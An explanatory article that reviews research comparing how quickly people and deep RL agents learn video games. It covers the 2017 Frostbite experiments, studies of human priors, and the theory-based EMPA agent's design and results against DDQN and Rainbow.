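# Human and deep reinforcement learning in Atari games: the work of Tsividis, Tenenbaum, Gershman and colleagues

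## How fast people learn an Atari game: the 2017 experiments

Reinforcement learning (RL) means learning which actions bring reward by acting in an environment and observing the results. In a video game the reward is usually the score. A model-free learner directly estimates how much reward each action will bring in a given situation, corrects its estimates as it plays, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. A model-based learner learns how the environment works and plans with that knowledge. Sample efficiency is how much a learner achieves for a given amount of experience.

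In deep RL, a neural network chooses actions or estimates their value, often from screen images. It drew wide attention in February 2015, when DeepMind published its Deep Q-Network (DQN), a model-free system that played games from the Atari 2600, an early home console. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported that one network design, given only the pixels, the available actions and the score, reached more than 75% of a professional player's level in over half of 49 games.

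People also bring intuitive theories to a new game. An intuitive theory is a person's everyday causal understanding of a domain, such as how objects move or what agents want. Infants already expect objects to be solid and to go on existing, and a child who watches someone play an unfamiliar game can guess that the figure on the screen is trying to reach some things and avoid others. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues used the Atari game Frostbite to ask why people learn so much faster than DQN. Two of them, Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT and Samuel Gershman of Harvard, then worked with Pedro Tsividis and others on the human experiments of 2017. This line of work later led to EMPA, the game-learning agent presented in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021).

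### The problem posed by Frostbite

In Frostbite the player steers a figure who must build an igloo and reach it before a timer runs out. Ice floes drift left and right across the water. Jumping onto a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing. Fish earn extra points, while the water, birds, crabs, clams and bears are hazards.

All this takes planning several jumps ahead, and DQN did badly at it. After 200 million frames, which Lake and colleagues put at 924 hours of play, it scored less than 10% of what a professional games tester scored after about two hours of practice. A variant from November 2015 reached 83% of the tester's score, but it needed far more practice than the tester. It had reached only 19% after 116 hours and less than 3.5% after two, while random play earns about 1.5%.

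Tomer Ullman and Tenenbaum each played the game after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Within 20 minutes of practice, their best scores were 7,810 and 6,710 points, against the tester's average of 4,335. This is an anecdote about two people who had thought hard about the game, and it compares best scores with an average, but it suggested what a proper experiment might find.

### Learning curves for four games

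For *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played one game they had not played before, for at least 15 minutes, and earned $2.00 plus a bonus of up to $2.00 based on cumulative score. The researchers named the working keys, which were the arrows and the space bar, and left players to discover everything else for themselves.

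The four games were Frostbite (71 players), Venture (18), Amidar (19) and Stargunner (19). Tsividis and colleagues chose Frostbite and Venture because people outscore the machine even after it has finished training, and Amidar and Stargunner because the machine outscores people.

The machine was a Double Deep Q-Network (DDQN), a refinement of DQN. Suppose it takes action A in situation S, receives reward R and arrives in situation S′. It then computes an error:

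δ = R + γ · Q_target(S′, a*) − Q(S, A)

Here Q is the network's estimate of total future reward, a* is the action that Q rates highest in S′, Q_target is an older copy of the network, and γ discounts later rewards. Training adjusts the network to shrink δ. The method is called "double" because one copy picks a* and the other values it, which keeps the estimates from running too high. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) kept a memory of a million past moments and replayed those with large errors more often. The 2017 comparison uses the curves from their paper, *Prioritized Experience Replay*. The procedure does not distinguish a bird from a patch of sky until the network has learned, by reducing δ, to respond to them differently.

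Tsividis and colleagues compared the human scores with the DDQN's scores after 10, 25 and 200 million frames, or 46, 115 and 920 hours of play. Each person played for 15 minutes, which is 54,000 frames at 60 frames a second, so the DDQN's shortest training period was about 185 times as long and its longest about 3,700 times. The DDQN also used replay, training repeatedly on stored moments from its games, which widens the gap further.

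People beat random play within the first minute. In all four games, they took only a few minutes to pass the scores the DDQN reached after 10 million and 25 million frames, and in Frostbite and Venture they also passed its final score. Within 15 minutes they reached the level of DeepMind's human tester in every game except Amidar, where they were approaching it.

The plots partly favor the human players, because each human point is the best score that the person had reached so far. A curve can therefore never fall, and one lucky game raises it permanently, whereas the tester's benchmark is an average over many games. Tsividis and colleagues also describe the curves in words without reporting what share of players crossed each line. Each DDQN curve comes from a single training run, and Schaul and colleagues found that runs differ substantially. These limitations could not explain a gap of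 two or three orders of magnitude in playing time, but they do weaken the claim of "expert level in 15 minutes".

The DDQN's superiority in Amidar seems to depend a good deal on where the game starts. Schaul and colleagues also tested their agents from starting positions taken from human games, where repeating one memorised sequence doesn't help. On that test, their best DDQN variant scored 218 points in Amidar, against 1,540 for a human.

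The comparison with people also depends on which agent was used. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) argues that even DQN-like agents can learn from much less data than the usual comparisons imply, and later deep RL agents have needed less.

### Is the comparison fair?

Tsividis and colleagues themselves called the comparison at 10 and 25 million frames unfair, because people start with a working visual system and the DDQN has to learn to see. They therefore compared rates of improvement at matched scores. For a given point on the DDQN's learning curve, they found where people had the same score and compared how many points per minute each was gaining there. The idea is that a network that already plays fairly well must have learned to see most of what matters, so having to learn to see should put it at less of a disadvantage.

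They plotted the rates for three games on a logarithmic scale and gave no figures in the text. They left out Venture because people immediately exceeded the DDQN's scores in the relevant range. The learning curves still allow a rough estimate of the difference. The DDQN played for about 69 hours between 10 and 25 million frames. People passed its scores at both points within minutes of starting. Even a player who took ten minutes to get from the first score to the second would have been about 400 times as fast.

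However, matching players on score only partly controls for vision, because two players with the same score may not see equally well, and the network keeps revising its visual features throughout training. It also doesn't control for the rest of what an adult knows. A reviewer of Lake and colleagues had argued more broadly that people and DQN may be solving different tasks, since a person comes to each game after years of related problems. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that people never start from scratch and that this is why they succeed. That seems right, but it changes the question from why people learn so fast to which prior knowledge helps them, and how.

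### What players knew before their first game

Tsividis and colleagues thought that knowledge about particular things, such as keys, doors, ice and birds, plays a minimal role in learning the game. They thought more general expectations matter: that the world consists of objects with properties one can learn, that objects are worth exploring, and that one can build a theory of how objects interact and use it to simulate and plan. To test this view, they ran three further versions of the Frostbite experiment.

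In one, they blurred the picture so that birds, fish, crabs and clams became unrecognisable coloured blobs. In another, players read the game's original instruction manual, which mostly described the objects, their roles and the goal, and answered a short questionnaire to check that they had understood it. In the third, players watched a recording, lasting 1 minute 26 seconds, of someone else's game that ranked at the 79th percentile of all the Frostbite games in the main experiment. They measured each player's score in their first game.

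| Condition | Players | Mean first-game score | 95% interval | p-value against normal play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 | – |
| Blurred objects | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 | 0.663 |
| Instruction manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 | 0.0001 |
| Watching another player | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 | 0.002 |

The argument from these numbers to model-building goes as follows.

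1. If people learned Frostbite quickly because they know what birds and fish are, hiding the birds and fish should have lowered their scores. It had no detectable effect.
2. If people learn by building a model of the game, then information that helps them build one should raise their scores from the start. The manual multiplied the mean by about five, and watching another player by about three. Normal players needed some five minutes to reach 1,000 points.
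3. Someone who watches a good player might simply copy what he or she did. A manual offers no performance to copy.
4. So the readers, at least, probably turned a description of the game into a model and used the model to decide what to do.

For the last step, Tsividis and colleagues said only that the result "hints at the possibility" of such a model. They also offered an explanation for the first step. A bird might be food or an attacker, so recognizing one tells a player little about its role in the game, and the birds in Frostbite push the player around, which no real bird of that size could do.

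### Where the argument is weak

The argument relies on step 1 more than the data justify. The blurring hid the identity of the game's animals, but Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the water, ice floes and igloo remained clearly recognisable. A newcomer can learn the most from these parts, because people already know that they can drown in water, stand on a floe and shelter in an igloo.

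Even for the animals, the failure to find an effect is weak evidence that blurring has none. The published intervals imply standard errors of roughly 96 and 103 points for the two means, which give a 95% interval for the difference of about −215 to +337. The data therefore do not exclude a loss of 215 points, which would be 60% of the normal mean. First-game scores were also low in both groups, which would make a harmful effect hard to detect, and most of a first game is over before people have learned much. The authors report no result on whether blurring slows people's learning over the following 14 minutes.

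The evidence for step 2 is much better, since neither interval overlaps with the one for normal play. However, the manual group's interval implies a standard deviation of about 3,000 points, well above the group's mean, so a minority of excellent games must account for much of the advantage. Also, no group read something irrelevant and then answered questions about it, a control that would have shown how much of the gain came from attention and effort.

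As for steps 3 and 4, a manual describes how the game works, but it also lets the reader extract plain advice such as "jump on the white floes". A player who followed that advice would score well without simulating anything. More importantly, the manual group shows that people can use a theory they are given. It is plausible that people without a manual build the same kind of theory from play, but these conditions test that only indirectly.

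A later experiment supports the benefit of verbal information. In *Language and Experience* (2025), Colas, Mills and colleagues, again including Tenenbaum, had 120 people play video games drawn as grids of coloured squares, so players could not benefit from recognising familiar objects such as birds or ice. A third of them learned from play alone, while the others also read advice written by an earlier human or computer player. The advice sped up learning, reduced risky encounters and helped players make key discoveries sooner.

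### Removing prior knowledge piece by piece

Tsividis and colleagues had not manipulated the general expectations that they thought decisive. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did so in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a platform game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game in different ways without changing its underlying structure. A different group of 120 Mechanical Turk workers played each version. The players were told to finish as fast as possible but were not told anything about the goal.

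| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual key pattern | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background texture disguises platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects carry misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
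| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All visual knowledge about objects removed | 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

In the last version people moved almost at random, and many gave up, so the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Some who finished said they had done it by memorising. Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys slowed players much less, and they took about three minutes.

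Dubey and colleagues concluded that the most important piece of knowledge is that visibly distinct things are worth investigating, followed by the expectation that things which look alike behave alike. Knowing what an object is, or what one can do with it (its "affordance"), came after these. The ranking fits what Tsividis and colleagues had said about general expectations, but it is a little less secure than the totals suggest, because the versions build on each other. Plain blocks alone raised the time from 1.8 to 4.3 minutes, a factor of 2.4. Adding decoys to the plain blocks raised it to 7.7 minutes, a further factor of 1.8, so the decoys added more minutes but a smaller proportional increase. Building one version on another is partly unavoidable, since hiding where the objects are also hides what they are.

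To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to look at, the researchers ran an RL agent with a built-in drive to explore on a smaller version, because the full game was too hard for it. The agent took as long with plain blocks, decoys or disguised platforms as without them. Only the loss of visual similarity slowed it, by a factor of nearly two. The researchers attributed this to the type of network, which is designed to treat similar image patches alike. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million.

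### Do the two studies agree?

The two experiments seem to conflict on whether recognising objects helps. Blurring made no detectable difference in Frostbite, but replacing objects with plain blocks more than doubled the solving time in the platform game. In the platform game, however, recognising the objects reveals the goal. Nearly everyone who could see a key and a door went to the key first, compared with 42 of 120 players who saw plain blocks. In blurred Frostbite, players can't make out the fish but can still make out the igloo. The experiments also used different measures, the score in a first game for Frostbite and the time to complete the whole task for the platform game. The results probably mean that recognising objects helps to the extent that a game uses them in the expected way, and that the Frostbite experiment was poorly suited to detecting the benefit.

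There is more agreement that people's speed depends largely on general expectations. People still finished the platform game in about four minutes when the meaning of every object was hidden, so knowledge of keys and doors cannot fully explain their speed. They lost most of that speed when the general expectations were removed too.

Neither study, though, shows that the expectations work through a causal model. Knowing that distinct objects are worth a visit would help any learner, including a model-free one, because it shortens the search for reward. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model trained on images and text scores an RL agent's stored experiences and the agent replays the promising ones more often. When the researchers redrew keys as lava and doors as boxes, only in the images given to the scoring model, the agent learned more slowly and succeeded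 less often. What the scoring model had learned about the appearance of keys and doors had therefore helped the agent, solely by affecting which experiences it replayed.

Pouncy and Gershman, two of the 2017 authors, later revised their position on the content of people's theories. In *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning* (2022), they still held that people learn games by building theories about objects and their relations. But they found that people are also biased toward theories with particular content, not only a particular form, and that an artificial learner with the same biases behaves more like a person.

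## How the EMPA agent learns a game

The experiments with human players did not settle whether general expectations about objects speed up learning through a causal model of the game or only by shortening the search for reward. Tsividis, Tenenbaum, Gershman and five colleagues implemented the causal-model account in a program called EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. They call the general approach theory-based RL, which is model-based RL whose model is an explicit causal theory of objects, agents and their interactions. Tsividis had already described a model of this kind in his 2019 MIT doctoral thesis, *Theory-based learning in humans and machines*. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, a 2021 preprint, describes the full design. Gershman Lab's *Working papers* lists it as a 2026 article in *Philosophical Transactions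 A*.

EMPA works in a cycle. It observes the game, revises its description of the rules, and chooses a goal, which is either to find something out or to achieve something. It then searches a simulation of the game for actions that would reach the goal and carries them out. At each step, it presses one key or does nothing.

### Games as short descriptions

EMPA's theories are descriptions in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which researchers developed to quickly produce many simple two-dimensional games for testing learning programs. A VGDL description lists the types of object and how each type moves. An object may stay still, fly in a straight line, wander at random, or chase or avoid something. The description also specifies what happens when objects of two types touch, and how a player wins or loses. A separate map shows where everything starts, so one description can cover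 any number of levels.

Schaul, in *A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive Learning*, gives a complete example based on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player's figure must fetch a key and get to an exit without being caught by monsters. In plain words, some of its rules are:

- If a moving object runs into a wall, it steps back.
- If a monster touches the sword, the monster disappears.
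- If the figure touches the exit while holding the key, the exit disappears.
- The player wins when there are no exits left, and loses when there is no figure left.

Making the exit disappear lets the language express "reach the exit" as a count of objects. In Schaul's version, touching the key turns the figure into a different type of object. EMPA instead treats the key as something the figure carries, and a collision rule can depend on what the figure is carrying, for example by requiring at least one key.

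EMPA uses only part of VGDL. It considers 14 effects of a collision, including destroying, transforming, cloning or teleporting an object, pulling it along, collecting it and changing the score. In its models, nothing acts at a distance, and a game ends only when the number of objects of some type reaches zero. Several of the 90 games in the 2021 tests don't fit this last rule, because the player wins by surviving for 500 steps. An agent that avoids losing will still win those games, even if its model doesn't include the survival rule.

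### Modelling: scoring the possible descriptions

EMPA compares descriptions using Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) · p(θ)

Here θ is a candidate description, s is the sequence of game states so far, and a is the sequence of actions. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the description given what has happened. It is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed states under the description, and the prior is the description's probability before play began.

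The likelihood is the probability of the starting state multiplied by three factors for every step:

| Factor | What the description has to predict | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | Whether the player has won, lost or neither | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Collisions | Every event between touching objects, with no predicted event missing | 1 − ε if right, ε if wrong, where ε is small |
| Free movement | Where each object that touches nothing goes next | The product of the probabilities of the observed moves |

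This split is possible because an object's type alone determines how it moves when it touches nothing, while the result of a collision depends only on the collision rules. The ending conditions apply once all the objects have their new states.

A car in Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, might move one square to the right at every step. If cars always drive right at that speed, each observed move has a probability of 1. If cars move at random, each can stay put or go to any of four neighbouring squares, so each observed move has a probability of 1/5. If the two explanations began equally probable, the first is 125 times as probable as the second after three steps, and 3,125 times as probable after five. EMPA can learn this much by watching, so it waits for 15 steps at the start of a new game and five at the start of a new level before it tries to move.

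EMPA's prior is uniform, so every description it can consider has the same probability before play. Until the player first touches a spider, EMPA treats it as equally likely that the spider is deadly and that the player can pick it up. All of EMPA's prior knowledge of games lies in the limits of its hypothesis space, the set of descriptions it can consider. People differ from EMPA in this respect if Pouncy and Gershman are right that human players also favour theories with particular content.

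In practice, EMPA only approximates Bayesian inference. It keeps a full set of probabilities only for how each type of object moves. It stores just the most probable rules for what happens when objects collide. It also keeps a list of end conditions that could explain the wins and losses so far, and the planner tries to satisfy them all.

If a collision contradicts a stored rule, EMPA attributes the difference to what the player is carrying rather than to chance, and adds the smallest condition that would explain it. For example, if a door does nothing at first but wins the game after the player picks up a key, the new rule is that the door needs the key. The method relies on two types of object always interacting in the same way unless what the player carries changes the outcome. It would fail on a treasure chest that held gold only half the time. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge this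 limit and suggest that a more elaborate Bayesian model could learn such probabilities.

### Exploring: which collisions to bring about

With ten types of object, EMPA's hypothesis space contains more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games, because the possibilities for each pair of types multiply. EMPA can work out what happens when each pair collides separately, so it needs few collisions to tell these games apart. Ten types form only 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of different types, and collisions between objects of the same type would add at most ten. This count, which the 2021 paper does not give, explains much of the agent's speed.

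A game with only three types of object has three pairs of types. If each pair had exactly one of the 14 effects, there would be 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744 possible sets of collision rules, but three collisions, one for each pair, would be enough to identify the right set.

One collision can be enough to learn how two types of object interact, because the model assumes that objects affect each other only by touching, that the effect depends only on their types, and that it is the same every time. If the figure touches a spider and dies, any description without that rule gets the factor ε for that step, while one that explains everything that happened gets 1 − ε. If ε is 0.01, the odds shift by a factor of 99 in favor of the description that explains everything. A description also gets ε if it predicts something that doesn't happen, such as the score changing when the spider kills the figure.

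Because the informative events are easy to list under these assumptions, EMPA sets them as goals directly, without computing which sequence of actions would be expected to yield the most information. It sets a goal of contact between every pair of object types that it has not yet seen touch. When it learns that the number of objects of some type can fall, it also sets a goal of bringing that number to zero, to find out whether this ends the game. The planner receives these goals and may work out a long route just to touch one unfamiliar object.

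When the player's figure picks something up, the agent restores to its list all the contact goals that involve the figure, because the item may change what happens on contact. A key might open a door, but under EMPA's rules it might equally let the figure walk through walls or survive a spider. With ten types, at most nine pairs are restored, and the other 36 stay settled. The retests can be risky, since finding out whether the key protects against spiders means touching a spider again.

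### Planning: goals, subgoals and distances

The planner uses the most probable description as a simulator. In most of these games, reward comes only at the end of a long series of correct moves, so a search that relied on the game's own reward would have no guidance for most of that series. EMPA therefore works out intermediate rewards from the rules in its description.

Suppose its best description is that the player wins by collecting all the diamonds. The goal is a state with no diamonds, and a subgoal is any state with fewer diamonds than there are now. A "goal gradient" is a preference for states in which the figure is closer to the nearest diamond. The value of an imagined state is the sum of three terms:

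V = R_goal + R_subgoal + R_gradient

The goal term is effectively plus infinity for a win, minus infinity for a loss and zero otherwise. For a win that requires removing every object of some type, with n of them left and the nearest at distance d, the published formulas for the other two terms reduce to:

R_subgoal = 100 / n

R_gradient = −d / n²

The designers chose the weight of 100, which sets how much progress in the count matters compared with progress in distance. The following values come directly from the formulas:

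| Diamonds left | Subgoal term | Gain from moving one square closer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |

The large weight on the subgoal term ensures that collecting a diamond is clearly worthwhile even when the nearest remaining one is far away, which makes the gradient term worse. If the figure takes the first of three diamonds from one square away and the next is 12 squares off, the gradient term drops from −0.11 to −3, but the subgoal term rises from 33.3 to 50.

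The distance can also be between two objects other than the player's figure. In a game where the player wins by getting rid of blue potions, which disappear when they touch fire, EMPA uses its collision rule that fire removes potions and values states in which the two are close. If losing an object would lose the game, the sign is reversed, so the planner favors states in which that object is far from whatever destroys it.

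With these values EMPA runs a best-first search:

1. It takes the most valuable imagined state that it has not yet explored, beginning with the present one.
2. It simulates every possible action from that state.
3. It drops any resulting state that contains nothing new and keeps the others for further search.
4. It stops when a state meets its current aim, and otherwise goes back to step 1 until it reaches a limit on the number of imagined states.

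EMPA keeps a table of simple facts that have been true at some point in the search, such as "the key is gone" or "the box is at column 4, row 7". A state counts as new, and the search keeps it, only if it makes some fact true for the first time. If the figure steps left and then right, ends up where it began facing the same way, and nothing else has changed, the search drops that path. In games with many moving objects, almost every state would count as new, even if the figure stood still. EMPA therefore ignores the positions of randomly moving objects and of the figure's own projectiles, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the number of times the figure has been in the same position.

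The planner has three modes. It starts each game in short-term mode, where it accepts any plan that reaches a subgoal, a contact goal or a win. It imagines at most 200, 500 or 1,000 states, a limit it picks at random. It switches to long-term mode if the search fails and either only the figure moves or the agent has lost twice in the same way. A plan must then lead to a possible win or an unexplored contact, not just a subgoal. The limit starts at 1,000 states, and after repeated failures EMPA doubles it and restarts the level. If a short-term search fails in a game that is still changing, the planner uses "stall" mode for one cycle, searching up to 50 states for a short plan that avoids losing.

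EMPA's planner has goals for exploring and goals for winning at the same time, and it follows the first acceptable plan it finds. No separate setting determines how much it explores and how much it tries to win. EMPA also allows for more than one way to win a game, so it may keep exploring after it has found one.

While it carries out a plan, EMPA compares each new state with the one it predicted. It replans if the figure it controls is not where it predicted, or if a dangerous object has moved unexpectedly and is within three squares. Other errors don't interrupt the plan, which greatly reduces computation in games with a lot of irrelevant movement.

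### Learning Zelda

The 2021 paper illustrates the whole cycle with Zelda, in which the player must get a key and take it to a door while avoiding spiders.

At first EMPA stays still. It observes that the spiders move but hasn't learned how, so it predicts random movement. After several steps it has learned enough about their motion to begin planning. It does not yet have rules for what happens when it touches an object, so it sets the goal of touching one object of each type and follows the first route its search finds.

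Within several dozen steps, EMPA has learned that walls block the figure and that spiders are deadly. It has not yet tested the key or the door, so it now plans routes to them that avoid the spiders. After a few hundred steps, it has picked up the key. This changes what the figure carries, so every contact goal involving the figure returns, and EMPA tests the walls, the spiders and the door again. About a hundred steps later, it has tried everything both with and without the key, and the only difference it has found is that touching the door while carrying the key wins the level.

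The next level has a different layout, but the rules are about types of object, not places, so EMPA immediately plans a route to the key and then to the door. It may also detour to touch a bat or a scorpion, since these types did not appear before.

A learner that explores by acting at random would have to reach the key and then the door by luck before it received any sign that either mattered. EMPA reaches both on purpose because they are unfamiliar, before it has any evidence of their value. This is very close to the expectation that Dubey and colleagues found most important in people, that visibly distinct things are worth investigating. In EMPA, though, the expectation works through a causal model, which determines which contacts would still be informative and how to bring them about.

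### Earlier agents that learned rules about objects

EMPA's designers say it draws on earlier decision models based on objects and relations. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of an RL problem, specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. The simplest version treats every state separately, so an agent that bumps into a wall in one place learns nothing about walls elsewhere.

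Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, defined the effects of actions by the types of object involved. They built on the relational decision processes that Guestrin and colleagues had introduced for planning in 2003. They tested the idea on a standard puzzle in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger on a grid. On a 5 × 5 grid, their agent needed 529 steps to learn the best behaviour from six test positions, while a comparison agent without object types needed 1,676. On a 10 × 10 grid, which had about 14 times as many states, the object-based agent needed 821 steps and the other needed 19,866.

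They also ran their agent on a real Atari game, Pitfall, where it learned the best way across the first screen in 494 actions, which took 4,810 frames, or about 80 seconds of play. This was only one screen of a fully predictable game, and the researchers supplied a program that picked out the objects by colour, along with the relevant relations, such as touching from the left or standing on a ladder. Even so, the result shows that much of the gain in speed from object-level rules was available 13 years before EMPA. The agent also explored deliberately, by treating any outcome it couldn't predict as if it led to the highest possible reward.

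The system in *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) went further in learning the rules from data. It learned small cause-and-effect rules about neighbouring objects in the ball-and-bricks game Breakout, and could then play altered versions without more training. It explored by occasionally taking a random action, which would rarely uncover something like the key and door in Zelda.

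Like EMPA, Schema Networks received objects rather than pixels, so some or all of the benefit could come from the input alone. Vicarious, the company that built Schema Networks, reported in *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017) that giving the same object information to a model-free deep RL agent only slightly improved its performance on altered games. This is some evidence that the learned rules matter too, but it concerns transfer to altered games rather than the speed of learning the first one.

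EMPA's main addition to this line of work is that all its parts use the same language of objects, goals, collisions and endings. The agent can therefore use one description of the game to predict what will happen, generate experiments and set intermediate rewards.

### What the designers supply

EMPA does not begin from nothing, and what it has at the start bears directly on any comparison with people or other agents. Its designers provide:

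- A symbolic and fully observed state. EMPA receives the type and position of every object, the kind of event that occurs in each collision, what the player is carrying, and whether the player has won or lost. It never has to interpret an image or infer something hidden.
- The identity of the player's figure, including how it can act and what projectile it fires, if any.
- The identity of the walls and the fact that they don't move. EMPA still has to discover that they block other objects. The designers say that it could also learn to identify the figure and the walls, at the cost of more computing.
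- The VGDL rule types: the possible kinds of movement, the 14 collision effects, conditions on what the player carries, and endings that depend on a count reaching zero. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, regard this restricted language as a major limitation, and their own agent writes its models in Python.
- A game engine that can run any such description, and the planner's scoring formulas. These come with some special rules for games with items and weapons. For instance, picking up an item counts as a subgoal, and after firing a shot the planner simulates ahead to see what it hits.
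- Up to 24 hours of computing for each game, during which the game waits for EMPA's next action. The designers allowed this much because they had not optimised the game engine, which slows down considerably when a game has many objects or rules.

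## EMPA against people and deep RL agents

EMPA should learn quickly because so much is built in, and the 2021 paper tested whether it learns as quickly as a person. People, EMPA and two deep RL agents played the same 90 games. The agents were the DDQN and Rainbow, which combines the DDQN with several other improvements to DQN, including prioritised replay. The results below come from the 2021 preprint. Gershman Lab lists the journal version in volume 384 of *Philosophical Transactions A*.

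### Ninety games in coloured blocks

Tsividis and colleagues started from 27 base games. They took 17 from the General Video Game AI competition, a contest for programs that play unfamiliar games, and designed the other ten to pose particular learning problems. They made one to four variants of each game by changing its objects, their movements, or the conditions for winning and losing. In Frogs, for example, the player crosses a river on floating logs. One variant has no logs, but the player can throw mud into the water to build bridges. Each game had four to six levels, with the same rules but different layouts.

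Each of the 300 human players played six games in random order, never two versions of the same game, and 20 people played each game. They earned $3.50 plus a bonus of up to $1.00. As in the 2017 experiments, the researchers told them only which keys to use. Players could restart a level, or give up on a game if they had made no progress for several minutes. The researchers excluded from the analysis any game a player reported playing before.

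Every object appeared as a plain block of one colour, and the colours were different for each player. The blocks did not resemble real objects, whereas people could still recognise the water and the igloo in the blurred version of Frostbite. Players still knew that they were playing a video game and had the expectations that come with that.

People played the games in real time, while for the programs the game waited for each action, which could be to do nothing. Tsividis and colleagues therefore measured experience in agent steps, meaning actions by the player, instead of ticks of the game's clock. By this measure, a person seems to use no steps while waiting for a gap in the traffic, while a program uses one on every tick it waits. On the other hand, only the people had to react in time.

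### Measuring efficiency

The paper's measure of efficiency multiplies the share of levels won by the number of levels won per step:

efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / agent steps)

In the puzzle game Bait, the player must fetch a key and take it through a door, pushing boxes into holes to clear the way. A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. An agent that wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less.

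The formula uses the number of levels won twice. In this example, the extra steps account for a factor of 250 and the missing levels for a factor of 6.25. An agent that never completes a level scores zero, however much it has learned about the game. The measure also combines learning with skill, since an agent that knows all the rules but takes long routes scores lower than one that takes short routes.

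### How the agents did

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. That is a generous definition of a match, because an agent that needed nine times as many steps as a person to win the same levels would still qualify. It looks much tighter beside the DDQN's results. The DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, more than 1,000 times on 45 and more than 10,000 times on 22. Sorted into bands, the games divide almost evenly:

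| DDQN's efficiency compared with people's | Games |
|---|---|
| At most 100 times lower | 23 |
| 100 to 1,000 times lower | 22 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 times lower | 23 |
| More than 10,000 times lower | 22 |

The typical gap was therefore about a thousandfold. Rainbow did no better on average, even with settings chosen for sample efficiency. Both networks had up to a million agent steps per game.

EMPA also failed clearly on Sokoban and on a version of the digging game Boulderdash, where it won a level in fewer than three of its ten runs. Sokoban's rules are simple (the player wins by pushing boxes into holes), so the trouble there is probably planning. EMPA's search keeps an imagined state only if some single fact in it is new. If the player has already stood on one square and the box on another in separate states, the search may discard the first state that combines these positions, even if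 the solution passes through it.

### Removing parts of EMPA

Tsividis and colleagues also ran EMPA with parts missing. Two versions kept the learned model and the planner but ignored the exploration goals. They pursued only wins and explored by acting at random, with the share of random actions falling from 100% to 10% over the first 1,000 or 2,000 steps. Five other versions kept the exploration goals but weakened the planner by removing subgoals, goal gradients, both of these, the rule that discards familiar states, or all three features.

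Damage to either part left EMPA unable to win many games, and it then failed about as often as the DDQN. An agent can thus have the right language for rules and a sound way of learning them, and still fail about as often as a network with neither. EMPA's speed therefore owes a good deal to the planner's hand-written scoring formulas, as well as to its causal theory.

The paper also suggests that nontrivial exploration and planning are a significant part of why people learn quickly. The ablations support this only indirectly. They show what EMPA needs when each search is limited to a certain number of simulated states, and people may search quite differently. Random action is also a weak substitute for EMPA's exploration. Many deep RL agents are built to seek out surprising events, but none of the seven versions was. Tsividis and colleagues argue that an agent built this way would still have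 to reach the key or the door by chance first.

### Does EMPA play like a person?

Two players can be equally efficient but behave quite differently, so the researchers compared what people and programs did during play. They sorted the objects in 78 games into four classes. Touching a positive object earns points or helps to meet a winning condition. An instrumental object, such as a key, is necessary for a solution or makes it much shorter. A negative object takes away points, makes the player lose the game or causes a long delay. All other objects are neutral.

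EMPA divided its contacts among these classes in much the same proportions as people did. It matched people more closely than the DDQN did, especially in slow games where nothing moves except the player's figure. People and EMPA took short, direct paths to objects they had not yet tried, and afterwards touched mostly the useful ones. Most of the DDQN's contacts were with neutral objects, because walls are the most common objects and an agent that moves at random keeps bumping into them.

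The DDQN differed most sharply from people and EMPA in how it dealt with danger. People and EMPA typically touched a deadly object only a handful of times over all their attempts at a game, whereas the DDQN typically did so hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to stay away.

These comparisons rule out the possibility that EMPA reaches human efficiency in a way wholly unlike people's. They are weaker evidence that people use EMPA's particular mechanism, because almost any agent that deliberately visits unfamiliar objects and remembers which ones are deadly would resemble people more than the DDQN does.

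Tsividis and colleagues also list ways in which EMPA and people differ:

- EMPA moves faster than most people can, so it finds solutions that depend on quick coordination and that people often don't attempt.
- EMPA always considers every available action, while people sometimes overlook a useful one.
- People expect a game to have only one way of winning, so they stop exploring sooner than EMPA does.

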